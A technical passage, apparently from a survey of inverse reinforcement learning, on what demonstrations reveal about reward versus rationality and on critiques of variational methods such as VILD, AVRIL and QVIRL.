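Sampling breaks the guarantee that the likelihood never falls, since an unlucky draw can lower it. This error is fairly harmless because it shrinks as the number of draws grows. In the thermostat example, replacing each posterior mean of β with the average of 50 draws from the posterior puts the weights off by about 10%, and the estimate of θ varies around 0.23 with a standard deviation of about 0.026. With 5,000 draws the standard deviation is 0.0026. A sampler that gets stuck is a worse problem. Bogert and Doshi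 point out that Gibbs sampling may fail to converge when movements are nearly deterministic, as a robot's are, because each hidden position is then almost fixed by its neighbours. They restart the sampler repeatedly and average the results, but averaging can't recover a part of the posterior that every restart misses.

A restricted approximating family causes an error that more sampling cannot remove. For example, if all four thermostat users had to share a single q, their weights would be equal and the estimate would stay at 1.00, whether the analyst took 50 draws from q or 5 million.

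## What demonstrations can reveal about reward and rationality

Many combinations of reward and rationality give the demonstrations the same exact marginal likelihood, so any choice between them comes from the analyst's assumptions. An exact E-step removes the error caused by a poorly chosen q, but it does not help distinguish these combinations.

### Reward and rationality enter as a product

Multiply every reward by a positive number c and divide β by c. The proof that behaviour stays the same takes two lines:

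cQ*(s,a) = c r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) max cQ*(s′,a′)

(β/c) · cQ*(s,a) = β Q*(s,a).

The first line is the Bellman equation multiplied by c, so the optimal Q-values for the new reward are cQ*. The second line shows that the exponent in the Boltzmann model stays the same, so the action probabilities do too. A careful person with mild preferences therefore behaves the same way as a careless person with strong ones.

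When demonstrators share a reward, their choices also reveal their relative rationality. Suppose one person's log-odds in two types of choice are 2 and 4, and another's are 0.5 and 1. The second reward difference must be twice the first, and the first person must be four times as rational as the second. The data don't determine the absolute sizes. The differences could be 1 and 2 with rationalities of 2 and 0.5, or 10 and 20 with rationalities of 0.2 and 0.05. The data can also contradict the assumption of a shared reward, as they would if a third person had log-odds of 1 and 3. With n people and m types of choice, there are nm log-odds to explain and only n + m − 1 free parameters once the scale is fixed. With one type of choice, the two counts are equal, so the data can't test whether the reward is shared.

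Averaging over β does not remove the problem. If the distribution of β in the population is unknown, the marginal likelihood stays constant when θ grows by a factor c and everyone's β shrinks by the same factor. Two runs of EM with free levels bₖ can then end at rewards of different sizes and equal likelihood. (In a posterior over both quantities, the same combinations form a long ridge.)

### Fixing the scale

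The analyst has to choose a unit for the reward. One way is to normalise it, for instance by setting the worst outcome to 0 and the best to 1. The reward in the thermostat example was normalised tacitly, by giving everyone's reward the same curvature. Another way is to use a reference option of known value. If the demonstrator sometimes chooses between sums of money, those choices determine β per euro, and the other rewards can then be expressed in euros, provided the demonstrator is equally careful in both kinds of choice.

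A prior on β also fixes the scale, but then the estimated size of the reward reflects the prior. Rescaling the prior so that every β is twice as large halves the estimated reward without changing the maximum value of the likelihood.

The scale of the reward is irrelevant when planning for one person, because a reward and its double have the same optimal policies, but it matters when someone adds rewards together. Suppose Ana prefers a warm room with log-odds of 4, and Ben prefers a cool one with log-odds of 2. If both have β = 1, the sum of their rewards favours the warm room. If Ana's β is 4 and Ben's is 1, the reward differences are 1 and 2, and the sum favours the cool room. Ana and Ben do not share a reward, so their choices do not determine the ratio of their rationalities. The same difficulty arises when a designer adds a hand-written safety penalty to a learned reward, since doubling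 the learned reward has the same effect on the plan as halving the penalty.

The scale also matters for stating how strong a preference is. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) collect all the rewards that fit the data into a feasible set, define a loss that measures error for the intended use, and pick the answer whose worst loss over the set is smallest. Suppose a person's log-odds for B over A are 2, and the analyst knows only that β is either 1 or 4. The reward difference is then either 2 or 0.5. For choosing between A and B, the worst-case loss is zero because B is better either way. For reporting the strength of the preference, the safest answer is 1.25, which is wrong by at most 0.75. Picking one of the two feasible values, as most existing methods in effect do, risks an error of 1.5. The safest answer does not itself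 fit the data in this example, and Lazzati and Metelli note that this can happen in general.

### What remains open when β is known

Knowing β fixes the reward's scale but does not fully determine the reward. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that a Boltzmann policy with known β determines the reward up to two kinds of change.

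Potential shaping is one way to change the reward without changing the choice probabilities. It assigns each state a number Φ(s), with zero for states where the episode ends, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Along any path, the added terms cancel except for −Φ at the starting state, so all the Q-values in a state shift by the same amount and the choice probabilities stay the same. In the earlier example, a driver with γ = 0.9 could have 5 now or move to a state worth 10. Setting Φ to 10 in that later state and 0 elsewhere adds 9 to the reward for getting there and lowers the value of being there to 0. The Q-values of the two options are still 5 and 9, so we cannot tell from the choice whether the driver values the arrival or what follows it.

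The other change is possible only if the reward depends on the next state as well as on the action. An action that leads to either of two states with equal probability has the same Q-value whether the rewards are 0 and 10 or 5 and 5. If the environment later changes so that the first state always follows, one version of the reward gives 0 and the other gives 5. Skalse and colleagues show that the learned reward can be essentially arbitrary wherever the transitions have changed. Rewards of the form r(s,a) avoid this ambiguity.

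Noise makes the reward easier to identify if the form of the noise is known. The error rate of a Boltzmann chooser shows how much better one option is than another, while a perfect chooser's choices show only which is better. Skalse and colleagues point out that this benefit depends heavily on the exact structure of the noise. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states that, for a given β, the Boltzmann policy determines the optimal advantages (each action's Q-value minus the best Q-value in that state), and vice versa. If β is unknown, the policy determines only the product of β and the advantages.

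Observing people in a second environment can rule out shaping. For linear dynamics and quadratic rewards, *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) gives the condition under which two agents with the same reward but different dynamics or discount rates reveal that reward up to an added constant. More environments still do not determine the reward's scale, because the two-line proof holds in all of them at once.

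With limited data, some parts of the reward are much harder to learn than others. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) studies a close relative of the Boltzmann model with a fixed noise level and a reward that is linear in known features. It shows that demonstrations cannot identify θ in exactly those directions where the loss function has no curvature. In the remaining directions, the squared error, weighted by curvature, falls in proportion to 1/n for n demonstrations, so four times as many demonstrations halve the error. Because of this weighting, errors in nearly flat directions can be large even when the weighted error is small. Where the curvature is a hundredth as large, an error ten times as big counts the same. Those directions also amplify the bias of an approximate objective.

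All these results assume that the demonstrator discounts exponentially, multiplying a reward k steps away by γᵏ. People often appear to discount hyperbolically, and Skalse and Abate (2025) give an example in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*. Buying a gym membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16 and enjoying the benefits 30, and a reward k steps away is multiplied by 1/(1+k). Before the purchase, the plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so the person buys the membership. At the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so the person goes home. An analyst who assumes exponential discounting would have to explain the purchase as a mistake or a liking for memberships. Skalse and Abate prove that for agents with non-exponential discounting, IRL generally cannot identify even the correct optimal policy, although it can for Boltzmann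 demonstrators who discount exponentially.

### Separating altruism from personal reward

An observer who watches people together faces a further confound, since someone may pass a colleague an ingredient out of kindness or out of a wish to see the dish finished. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, model the effective reward of agent i in a group of n as

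Rᵢ = rᵢ + λᵢ/(n−1) Σ rₖ,

where rᵢ is the agent's own reward, the sum runs over the other members, and λᵢ is the agent's altruism. A negative λᵢ means that the agent gains from others' losses.

Observing one group leaves the personal rewards ambiguous even if every λᵢ is known. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that observing each agent in two groups determines altruism exactly and personal rewards up to a constant, if the companions' behaviour makes the two situations different enough. In a single group, an analyst can offset a wrong λᵢ by adjusting the estimated rewards. In a second group, the companions' rewards enter the sum differently, so the same adjustment no longer works. Adding one agent to a group of n is enough to form three groups in which everyone appears at least twice.

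The theorem assumes a known β that all agents share. Without that assumption, the reward scale is again undetermined, because multiplying everyone's rewards by c and dividing β by c changes nobody's behaviour. This rescaling does not change the altruism levels, because they are ratios. In practice, the paper puts a prior on β.

The experiments testing this idea used simulated three-player games with 512 states and a fixed budget of 200 trajectories. The best method had an altruism error of 0.024 when the trajectories came from four groups and 0.352 when they all came from one, on a scale where random guessing scores 1. Its error in personal rewards was also about seven times lower with four groups. The number of groups mattered much less for a second method, which uses a Boltzmann likelihood directly and whose altruism error fell from 0.059 to 0.040. That method's likelihood averages over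 β separately at every step, as if rationality were redrawn each time, although the simulated agents kept one β throughout.

In a simulated kitchen with three mildly antisocial chefs, the inferred rewards were used to build an assistant with any chosen level of altruism. With data from all three pairs of chefs, making the assistant more altruistic raised its partner's welfare almost exactly as much as it would have with the true rewards. With a rival method that learned from one pair, increasing the assistant's intended altruism sometimes made the partner worse off.

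### Scale and taste in economics

Economists have argued about the same confound for decades, calling β "scale" and the reward weights "taste". In *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, Hess and Train (2017) write the utility of an option with features x as α·x + ε/σ, where α represents a person's tastes, ε is unobserved and σ is the scale. Utility has no units, so multiplying by σ gives an equivalent model, (σα)·x + ε, in which only the product σα affects choices.

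If two groups have the same tastes, researchers can estimate how much their scales differ. Davis, Burton and Kragt describe models for this case that let the error variance depend on characteristics of the person or the task. In 1993, Swait and Louviere proposed a test of whether two data sets differ only in scale. These methods correspond to IRL with a shared reward and several rationalities.

The dispute concerns populations in which tastes vary as well. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* (2010) takes up the argument that much apparent variation in taste is really variation in scale, with some consumers choosing more randomly than others. It introduces a model that includes both and compares it with simpler models on ten data sets. *Can Scale and Coefficient Heterogeneity Be Separated in Random Coefficients Models?*, by Hess and Rose, calls attempts to disentangle the two misguided.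 Hess and Train explain that variation in scale makes all of a person's weights larger or smaller together, which produces correlations between them, but that tastes can also be correlated for other reasons. In one of their examples, people who respond strongly to rebates on efficient appliances also respond strongly to attractive loans. A model with ten features has 45 correlations between weights. The usual form of the generalised model replaces them with a single scale parameter, which absorbs whatever correlation the data contain, so a statistically significant scale parameter shows only that some correlation exists. Slides in Choice Modelling Academy's *Day 2 Session 2 B Mixed Logit* (2025) make the same point, saying that flexible models allow for differences in scale but "of course cannot disentangle" them.

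The latent-rationality model allows no differences in taste, so it would classify households that like both rebates and loans as more rational than households that care little for either. Ratios of rationality are therefore only as credible as the assumption of a shared reward. Hess and Train suggest testing such a restriction against a model with unrestricted correlations, but warn that failing to reject it may only mean that the dataset is too small.

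Ratios of weights are safer to interpret because the scale cancels. If a faster route has a weight of 2 and each euro of cost has a weight of −0.5, the person will pay up to 4 euros for the faster route, and doubling both weights does not change that amount.

### Limited planning instead of noise

Using a single β also assumes that errors depend only on how much reward is at stake. But a person may fail to find the best route through a complicated maze however much the destination is worth. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, give the example of an agent that prefers an orange star to a blue one but heads for the blue one when the orange is harder to find. No β above zero explains this, and neither does averaging over such values, because a Boltzmann demonstrator always gives the better of two options more than half the probability.

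In their latent inference budget model, the hidden quantity is how long the agent thinks. Each agent i has its own distribution over budgets b, with parameters ηᵢ, and the probability of an action is

p(a | s, θ, ηᵢ) = Σ p(b | ηᵢ) π(a | s, θ, b),

where the sum runs over budgets and π is the policy that results from planning for b steps. The model draws a new budget at every step. Summing over budgets would normally mean planning afresh for each one. Jacob and colleagues avoid this by using anytime algorithms, which have a usable answer ready at every stage and reach each stage from the one before with a fixed amount of work. A search to depth 20 passes through depths 1 to 19 on the way, so the exact sum costs no more than its last term. The authors can then fit the reward and the budget distributions directly, with no approximate posterior.

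Their first test used a maze with five exits, each with an unknown reward. Five simulated agents looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead, used a rule of thumb to estimate the value of the places they could reach, and sampled their actions from a softmax. The budget model recovered the agents' budgets almost perfectly and predicted 44% of held-out actions. A Boltzmann model with a latent β predicted 20%, and its inferred β did not distinguish the agents. A model that assumed every agent looked 20 steps ahead predicted 16%. The budget model had an advantage because it had also generated the data. They attribute its remaining errors to the inferred exit rewards, but some actions would have been unpredictable even with the true rewards because the agents chose at random.

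The scale confound is absent from this maze because the exit rewards also determine how much attention the agents give each exit under their rule of thumb. Multiplying all the rewards by c therefore changes more than the size of the values. The analyst can identify the scale only because they know this rule.

On human data the advantage nearly disappears:

| Data | Budget model | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
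| Simulated maze | 44% | 20% (latent β) |
| Colour game, players grouped by skill | 84.0% | 83.9% (latent β) |
| Colour game, rounds grouped by difficulty | 82.7% | 83.5% (latent β) |
| Chess, players grouped by rating | 44.17% | 43.77% (latent exploration constant) |

In the colour game, a speaker describes one of three colours so that a listener can pick it out, and the budget is the number of rounds of reasoning about the other player. A model with no such reasoning identified the right colour 83.3% of the time, which left little room for improvement. In chess, the budget is the amount of search before a move. The alternative model varied how widely the search explores instead of a Boltzmann β. The values of positions were learned beforehand instead of being inferred together with the budgets.

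The inferred budgets were more informative than the accuracies. In chess, they rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed. In the colour game, the model treated the weakest players as purely literal speakers and stronger ones as a mixture of literal and strategic. The inferred β showed no comparably clear pattern there.

### Limited memory

Forgetting can also look like carelessness, as a wrong belief did in the firefly task. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, model an agent that acts sensibly on faulty memories. In their simulated maze, the agent must look at an object in one room and then walk to the matching exit. At every step, it forgets each stored sighting with probability d, the decay rate. The agent accounts for this forgetting when it plans. At d = 0.4 it gathers extra sightings before leaving, at 0.7 it goes back to check, and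 at 1 it guesses without looking.

A nested particle filter infers the decay rate d online. An exact calculation would have to sum over everything the agent might remember, and the computation required would grow faster than exponentially with time. The filter instead keeps a set of candidate decay rates and, for each candidate, a set of possible memories. After every action, it updates the memories and gives more weight to the candidates under which that action was more likely.

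The error in the estimated decay rate, averaged over 11 true rates and five random seeds, had fallen by 90% after 45 steps and was 0.0087 after 100 steps. Similar rates can be hard to tell apart at first. In a run with a true rate of 0.4, the posterior was split between 0.4 and 0.6 for a time. The paper reports that noisier actions slow the inference, but under its formula the setting with slower inference makes actions less random, so that result is hard to interpret.

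The filter was given the reward, the layout of the maze and the form of the forgetting, and inferred only the decay rate and the current memories, so it did not have to distinguish an unusual preference from a bad memory. An assistant that Zhu, Katt and Kaski built on top of the filter learned to leave users with good memories alone, remind moderately forgetful ones of what they had seen, and tell those with severe memory loss where to go. An estimate of β alone could not have determined which help to give, because a reminder is useful to someone who has forgotten the object but not to someone who remembers it and turns the wrong way by accident.

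## Variational methods for estimating rewards

An exact E-step is impractical when the latent variable is a separate β for every state, the intended action at every step, or a whole reward function. Variational inference instead chooses the distribution with the highest ELBO from a given family. If the family does not contain the posterior, the ELBO stays below the log-likelihood. Many published methods also alter the ELBO to make it computable, and several of the altered objectives can exceed the log-likelihood.

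### Variational expectation-maximisation

The joint probability of behaviour and rationality is the prior times the likelihood. Substituting this into the ELBO for one demonstrator gives

ELBO = E_q[ Σₜ ln p(aₜ | sₜ, θ, β) ] − KL(q(β)‖p(β)),

where E_q denotes an average over q. The first term is high when q concentrates on values of β that make the demonstrator's actions likely. The second is a penalty for moving q away from the prior. Variational EM raises this sum with the same loop as exact EM but a different E-step. The analyst first chooses an approximating family, such as log-normal distributions for β. With θ fixed, the E-step adjusts each demonstrator's q within that family to raise the ELBO. The M-step then adjusts θ with every q fixed, as before, and the loop ends when the ELBO stops rising.

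Many implementations take small gradient steps on q and θ together instead of alternating between them. The likelihood can then fall while the ELBO rises, as with any inexact E-step.

The new E-step needs the gradient of an average with respect to the parameters of q, the distribution the average is taken over. The reparameterisation trick makes this possible by writing each sample from q as a function of those parameters and of noise from a fixed distribution. For example, a log-normal β equals exp(m + sε), where ε is a standard normal variable and m and s are the parameters of q. The program draws ε, computes β, and differentiates the ELBO's integrand with respect to m and s. Averaging over draws gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient. The trick doesn't apply directly to a choice among a few goals or a few levels of β, but the average is then a short sum that the program can compute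 directly.

The four thermostat users are a convenient test because their exact answer is known. With a separate log-normal q for each person, the best q has s² = 1/2 and a mean β of 4/(3 + (a−θ)²), which is also the exact posterior mean. The M-step uses only that mean, so variational EM makes the same updates as exact EM and reaches the same estimate, 0.23. Because the log-normal family does not contain the gamma posterior, a gap of 0.041 nats per person remains between the evidence lower bound and the log-likelihood. In this example the gap happens to be the same at every θ, so it does not move the maximum.

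Fitting m and s separately for each demonstrator becomes slow when there are many of them. Amortised inference trains one network, the encoder, to read a demonstrator's behaviour and output m and s. For the thermostat, the encoder would have to learn the function

m(a) = ln( 4/(3 + (a−θ)²) ) − 1/4.

This function peaks at θ, so the encoder has to be relearned as θ changes. An encoder linear in a could not represent the function, because settings far above and far below θ both indicate a low β. An encoder's errors therefore add to those of the approximating family.

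Variational autoencoders, which learn an encoder and a model of the data together, use the same construction. In robotics, *Self-Supervised Bootstrapping of Action-Predictive Embodied Reasoning* (2026) starts from this construction, treating a written chain of reasoning as the latent variable and the robot's action as the observation.

### Estimating expertise with VILD

In *Variational Imitation Learning with Diverse-quality Demonstrations*, Tangkaratt, Han and colleagues (2020) estimate demonstrators' expertise together with a reward. Their method, VILD, assumes that every demonstrator intends to act well but executes the intended action imprecisely. In state s, demonstrator k intends action a and executes action u, which is normally distributed around a with covariance Cₖ. A small Cₖ means high expertise. The intended actions are latent variables, but Cₖ is a parameter with one fitted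 value per demonstrator, so VILD does not average over expertise as the latent-rationality model averages over β.

The reward enters through a maximum-entropy model, in which good intended actions have exponentially higher weight. The log-likelihood has the form f − g. For each observed step, f contains

ln ∫ exp(r(s,a)) N(u; a, Cₖ) da,

an integral over the actions that the demonstrator might have intended. The other term, g, is the logarithm of the normalising constant, which sums over all possible trajectories.

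VILD uses one approximating distribution for each term. The one for f is a distribution over the intended action given the executed one. The best choice is proportional to exp(r(s,a)) N(u; a, Cₖ), which favours actions that are both close to the executed action and high in reward. Suppose the reward is −(a−2)²/2 and the demonstrator executes 0. The inferred intended action has mean 2Cₖ/(1+Cₖ), which is 0.18 for a skilled demonstrator with Cₖ = 0.1 and 1.82 for a clumsy one with Cₖ = 10. The approximating distribution for g is a policy, which VILD improves by reinforcement learning on the current reward.

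Each distribution gives a lower bound on its own term. Because g has a minus sign in the log-likelihood, however, the two errors work in opposite directions:

VILD's objective = log-likelihood − (gap in f) + (gap in g).

The objective is below the log-likelihood if the first gap is larger and above it if the second is larger. The algorithm therefore maximises over the reward, the covariances and the distribution of intentions, but minimises over the policy. If both inner problems are solved exactly, the objective equals the log-likelihood. In *VILD*, an earlier version, Tangkaratt, Han and colleagues (2019) note that this equality can fail because the family may not contain the best distribution or the optimiser may stop at a local solution. They expect deep neural networks to make the equalities approximately true.

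One restriction does more damage than that suggests. The distribution used for g gives every demonstrator's execution noise the same small covariance Σ, whatever Cₖ is. In a one-step task the true g does not depend on Cₖ, because the noise density integrates to 1 whatever its variance. VILD's approximation to g does depend on it, and subtracting that approximation cancels the term −½ ln Cₖ in f. In one dimension, if d² is the average squared distance between executed and inferred actions, the part of the objective that still involves Cₖ is

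−(d² − Σ)/(2Cₖ).

When d² exceeds Σ, this expression keeps rising as Cₖ grows, so the best fit would make every demonstrator infinitely noisy. Tangkaratt and colleagues add a regularisation term to prevent this, which in one dimension is exactly the missing −½ ln Cₖ. With d² = 1 and Σ = 0.01, the maximum is then at Cₖ = 0.99.

VILD also changes how much each demonstrator counts towards the reward. It samples demonstrators more often when their estimated noise is low, and corrects for this with a weight that cannot exceed 1. With two demonstrators, if VILD samples the skilled one 90% of the time, that demonstrator's weight is 0.5/0.9, which restores its proper share of one half. The other needs a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5 but gets 1, so it counts for a fifth of its proper share. The reward updates therefore no longer follow the gradient of the objective. Tangkaratt and colleagues acknowledge this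 bias and argue that it may help when the noise model is wrong.

This weighting accounts for most of VILD's advantage in three of four simulated robot tasks. The figures below, from the 2019 version, are returns under the true reward, averaged over five runs, with ten simulated demonstrators whose noise was normally distributed:

| Task | VILD with weighting | VILD without weighting | Best rival |
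|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4,559 | 1,848 | 1,244 |
| Ant | 3,719 | 1,426 | 1,417 |
| Walker2d | 3,470 | 2,132 | 1,795 |
| Humanoid | 3,781 | 4,840 | 4,274 |

VILD ranked the demonstrators' expertise accurately in these tests, but it estimated Cₖ less accurately for the worst demonstrators. It also did well in a lunar-landing task where the noise was not normally distributed, though only with the weighting. On about 5,000 steps of crowdsourced human control of a robot arm, the weighted version beat every method except one whose best setting was chosen using the true reward. All these tests measure the learned policy, which can be good even if the learned reward is wrong in states the policy never visits.

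### Encoders for latent types of demonstrator

An encoder can also infer what kind of driver or pilot produced a trajectory. Gruver, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Latent Variables*, give each agent a continuous latent type z with a normal prior and let all agents share one reward function r(s,a|z). An encoder q(z|τ) reads the agent's trajectory τ. The bound for one agent is the average under q of

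Σₜ r(sₜ,aₜ|z) − ln Z(z) − ln q(z|τ) + ln p(z),

where Z(z) is the normalising constant for an agent of type z. This is a true ELBO for a maximum-entropy path model, provided that ln Z(z) is exact.

In practice it isn't, because Z(z) sums over all possible trajectories. The paper handles the first two terms with adversarial IRL. A discriminator learns to distinguish demonstrated behaviour from a policy's behaviour, while the policy learns to produce behaviour that the discriminator cannot distinguish from the demonstrations. The reward is part of the discriminator. Gruver and colleagues add a loss, not part of the ELBO, for failing to reconstruct the demonstrated trajectory from z. Their printed loss for the encoder has the wrong sign, because minimising it would push q away from the prior, whereas the ELBO penalises that distance.

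On highway data, the latent type z reduced the average distance between generated and real trajectories only slightly, from 5.03 to 4.93 metres. For aircraft near airports, it reduced the distance from 670 to 596 metres. The true rewards are unknown in both cases, so the test cannot show whether z captured differences in what people wanted, in their skill, or in both.

*Multi-task Hierarchical Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Tamboli and colleagues, 2023) uses a latent task code for each trajectory and a latent skill for each step. The E-step samples both from encoder networks for each unlabelled demonstration. The M-step treats the samples as if they were observed and updates the reward, the policy and the encoders.

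The variational bounds in this method are on mutual information and its directed version, which measure how much a trajectory reveals about the codes that generated it. For the task code c, the bound is

I(τ; c) ≥ H(c) + E[ ln q(c|τ) ],

where I is the mutual information and H the entropy. The average runs over trajectories that the learner's own policy generated, for which the program knows the code because it chose it. The encoder therefore learns to read the learner's behaviour, and applying it to demonstrations is safe only to the extent that the two are alike. The gap in this bound is also the KL divergence from the posterior to q, the reverse of the one in the ELBO. Raising the bound makes trajectories more informative about their codes but gives no lower bound on the probability of the demonstrations.

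The method still learns good policies. On a task in which a simulated robot walks to varying goals, it scored 1,531, against 1,593 for the expert and 534 for a version without the task code. In a kitchen task with human demonstrations, it scored 353, against 400 for the expert and 84 without the code. The same approach could be used to infer a latent β, but none of these experiments varies rationality or compares the inferred codes with rationality.

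### AVRIL: a Gaussian posterior over rewards and one set of Q-values

When the task is to compute a posterior over rewards, the reward takes β's place as the latent variable, and q describes it directly. Chan and van der Schaar (2021), in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, begin with the true ELBO for this problem,

E_q[ ln p(D | R) ] − KL(q(R)‖p(R)),

with β fixed. It is a lower bound on the log evidence, the logarithm of the probability of the demonstrations D averaged over the prior on rewards. The difficulty is the first term. For every reward drawn from q, the program would have to solve a planning problem to get the Q-values, and it would then have to differentiate through the solution.

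Their method, approximate variational reward imitation learning (AVRIL), avoids this with two networks. The first is an encoder that takes a state, or a state and an action, and outputs the mean and variance of a normal distribution for the reward there. It amortises over states instead of over demonstrators. The second network outputs a single set of Q-values, Q̂, which takes the place of the Q-values of every reward in q. To keep the two consistent, AVRIL computes the reward that Q̂ implies for each observed transition, Q̂(s,a) − γQ̂(s′,a′), and adds a bonus for its being probable under q. The objective is the sum over transitions of

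ln p(a | s, Q̂, β) − KL(q(R(s,a))‖p(R(s,a))) + λ ln q( Q̂(s,a) − γQ̂(s′,a′) ).

The last term is a soft version of the Bellman equation. It penalises violations instead of forbidding them, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. It uses the demonstrator's actual next action a′ instead of the best one, so Q̂ describes the value of continuing as the demonstrator does. Training needs no planning, simulator or knowledge of the transition probabilities. Chan and van der Schaar could therefore apply the method to hospital records, from which they learned when doctors put intensive-care patients on ventilators.

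The objective is not a lower bound on the log evidence. At λ = 0, the networks are independent, so the encoder returns the prior, its KL penalty is zero, and Q̂ fits the observed actions as closely as it can. With a flexible enough network, the objective then reaches the highest attainable log-likelihood. This is at least as large as the log evidence, because the evidence is the likelihood averaged over the prior, and an average never exceeds the maximum.

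A positive λ causes a different problem, because the logarithm of a probability density can be arbitrarily large. Suppose the prior is standard normal and the encoder's mean equals the implied reward. The terms that involve the variance v are then

½[ (1−λ) ln v − v ].

For λ below 1, the best variance is 1 − λ. At λ = 0.5, the variance is 0.5 whether the demonstrator passed through that transition once or a thousand times, although the true posterior would normally narrow with more data. For λ above 1, the expression grows without limit as v approaches zero. A large λ therefore pushes the encoder towards false certainty, and a small one leaves it near the prior. Bajgar and colleagues observed both effects when they varied λ in gridworlds.

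If the soft constraint holds, the KL term can be read more simply as a penalty on the square of the reward that Q̂ implies. Chan and van der Schaar point out that AVRIL then amounts to imitating the observed actions while keeping the implied rewards small. This gives no reason to trust the variances, though it may be a sensible way to learn a policy.

### QVIRL: a correlated Gaussian over Q-values

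Q-based variational IRL (QVIRL), the method of Bajgar and colleagues, puts the approximate posterior on the optimal Q-values instead of the rewards. Computing rewards from Q-values takes one application of the Bellman equation,

R(s,a) = Q*(s,a) − γ Σ p(s′|s,a) max Q*(s′,a′),

whereas going from rewards to Q-values requires planning. Since each determines the other, a distribution over Q-values is also a distribution over rewards.

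The approximating family is a multivariate normal distribution, or a Gaussian process when states are continuous. For each state and action, an encoder outputs a mean, a standard deviation and an embedding, which is a list of numbers locating the pair in an abstract space. Pairs with nearby embeddings have highly correlated Q-values. A family without correlations would fit badly because choices reveal only differences between Q-values. The data may determine that one action is worth 1 more than another but leave the value of each uncertain, which a distribution without correlations cannot represent. AVRIL has no distribution over Q-values.

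The maximum in the Bellman equation is an obstacle, since the maximum of normal variables is not normal. QVIRL uses a method that Charles Clark published in 1961. For two normal variables with means μ₁ and μ₂, standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, and covariance c, the mean of the larger one is exactly

μ₁Φ(ν) + μ₂Φ(−ν) + ωφ(ν), with ω² = σ₁² + σ₂² − 2c and ν = (μ₁−μ₂)/ω,

where Φ and φ are the standard normal distribution function and density. A similar formula gives the variance. Clark's method replaces the maximum with a normal variable that has this mean and variance, compares it with the third action, and so on through the list. The moments are exact for two actions and approximate after that.

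Suppose a driver can move to a state where two actions are available, and their Q-values have means of 10 and 9 and standard deviations of 1. If the Q-values are independent, the mean of their maximum is 10.20, because the second action may turn out to be better. With a correlation of 0.9, it is 10.00. If moving to the state has an expected Q-value of 9 and γ is 0.9, the inferred reward for the move averages −0.18 in the first case and 0.00 in the second. Errors in the estimated correlations therefore cause errors in the inferred rewards. Bajgar and colleagues also tried using only the Q-value distribution of the action with the highest mean, and found that this simpler method usually works well too.

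QVIRL's training objective looks like an ELBO but differs in one place. For each demonstrated action, the ELBO contains the average of the log-probability under q. QVIRL first averages the probability and then takes the logarithm:

Σ ln E_q[ p(a | s, Q*) ] − KL(q(R)‖p(R)).

By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. QVIRL's objective is therefore never below the ELBO, and it can exceed the log evidence. The earlier example of one bad choice in the two-group population (β = 0 or 4) shows this with less arithmetic, using a latent β in place of latent Q-values. Its log evidence is −1.351.

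| Probability that q gives to β = 0 | ELBO | Objective with the log of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 50.0% (the prior) | −2.356 | −1.351 |
| 77.4% | −1.603 | −1.098 |
| 96.5% (the posterior) | −1.351 | −1.270 |

The ELBO reaches its maximum at the posterior, where it equals the log evidence. The other objective reaches its maximum away from the posterior, when q assigns 77.4% probability to β = 0, and there it exceeds the log evidence by 0.253 nats. The approximating family does not cause this mismatch, because q could be any distribution over the two levels.

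More data does not necessarily fix this. Suppose a person repeatedly chooses between two options and picks the better one 74.1% of the time, and β is known to be 1. The true posterior concentrates on a Q-value difference of 1.05. QVIRL's data term gives the same score to a q that is certain of 1.05 and a q split evenly between differences of 0 and 4, because both predict 74.1%. Only the KL term can separate them, and it favours whichever is closer to the prior. The ELBO, by contrast, would penalise the split q by 0.30 nats per choice. QVIRL in effect treats the demonstrator's Q-values as drawn afresh at every step, although a real demonstrator with stable wishes has one set throughout.

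Bajgar and colleagues call the loss "ELBO-like", and further approximations make it differ from the ELBO. They replace the averaged probability with a closed-form expression. In continuous environments, they compute the KL term only on batches of transitions and multiply it by an adjustable weight, so Bayes' theorem no longer determines the balance between prior and data. They also tried sampling with the reparameterisation trick instead of using the closed form, but in preliminary tests without extensive tuning it was slower and gave worse policies.

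QVIRL may still be accurate, but a high value of its objective does not establish this. The evidence has to come from comparisons with samples from the exact posterior, like those that Bajgar and colleagues made in small gridworlds.

### Bounds on something other than the likelihood

Gui and Doshi (2023), in *A Novel Variational Lower Bound For Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, add a binary variable O to each step, which is 1 if the action was optimal. The reward value and O are both latent. Their approximating distribution q(O|r) is a function of the action's estimated advantage, computed from the reward and a learned value function. They derive the bound

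ln p(τ) ≥ −Σₜ KL( q(Oₜ|rₜ)‖p(Oₜ|sₜ,aₜ) ) + terms that do not involve the reward.

The inequality is correct, but the left side does not involve the reward either. In this model, the probability of an action does not depend on whether it is optimal, so summing over O and r removes the reward from ln p(τ), and maximum likelihood cannot be used to estimate it. Choosing the reward to raise the bound only reduces the gap between the bound and ln p(τ), by making q(O|r) agree with p(O|s,a).

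Gui and Doshi replace p(O|s,a) with a classifier trained to tell the expert's actions from the learner's. The method therefore fits a reward-based score to the classifier's output, which changes as the learner improves. This resembles adversarial IRL more than maximum likelihood. The final objective also adds λ times the variance of the reward. Their theory calls for a small variance, so λ would have to be negative, since the objective is maximised.

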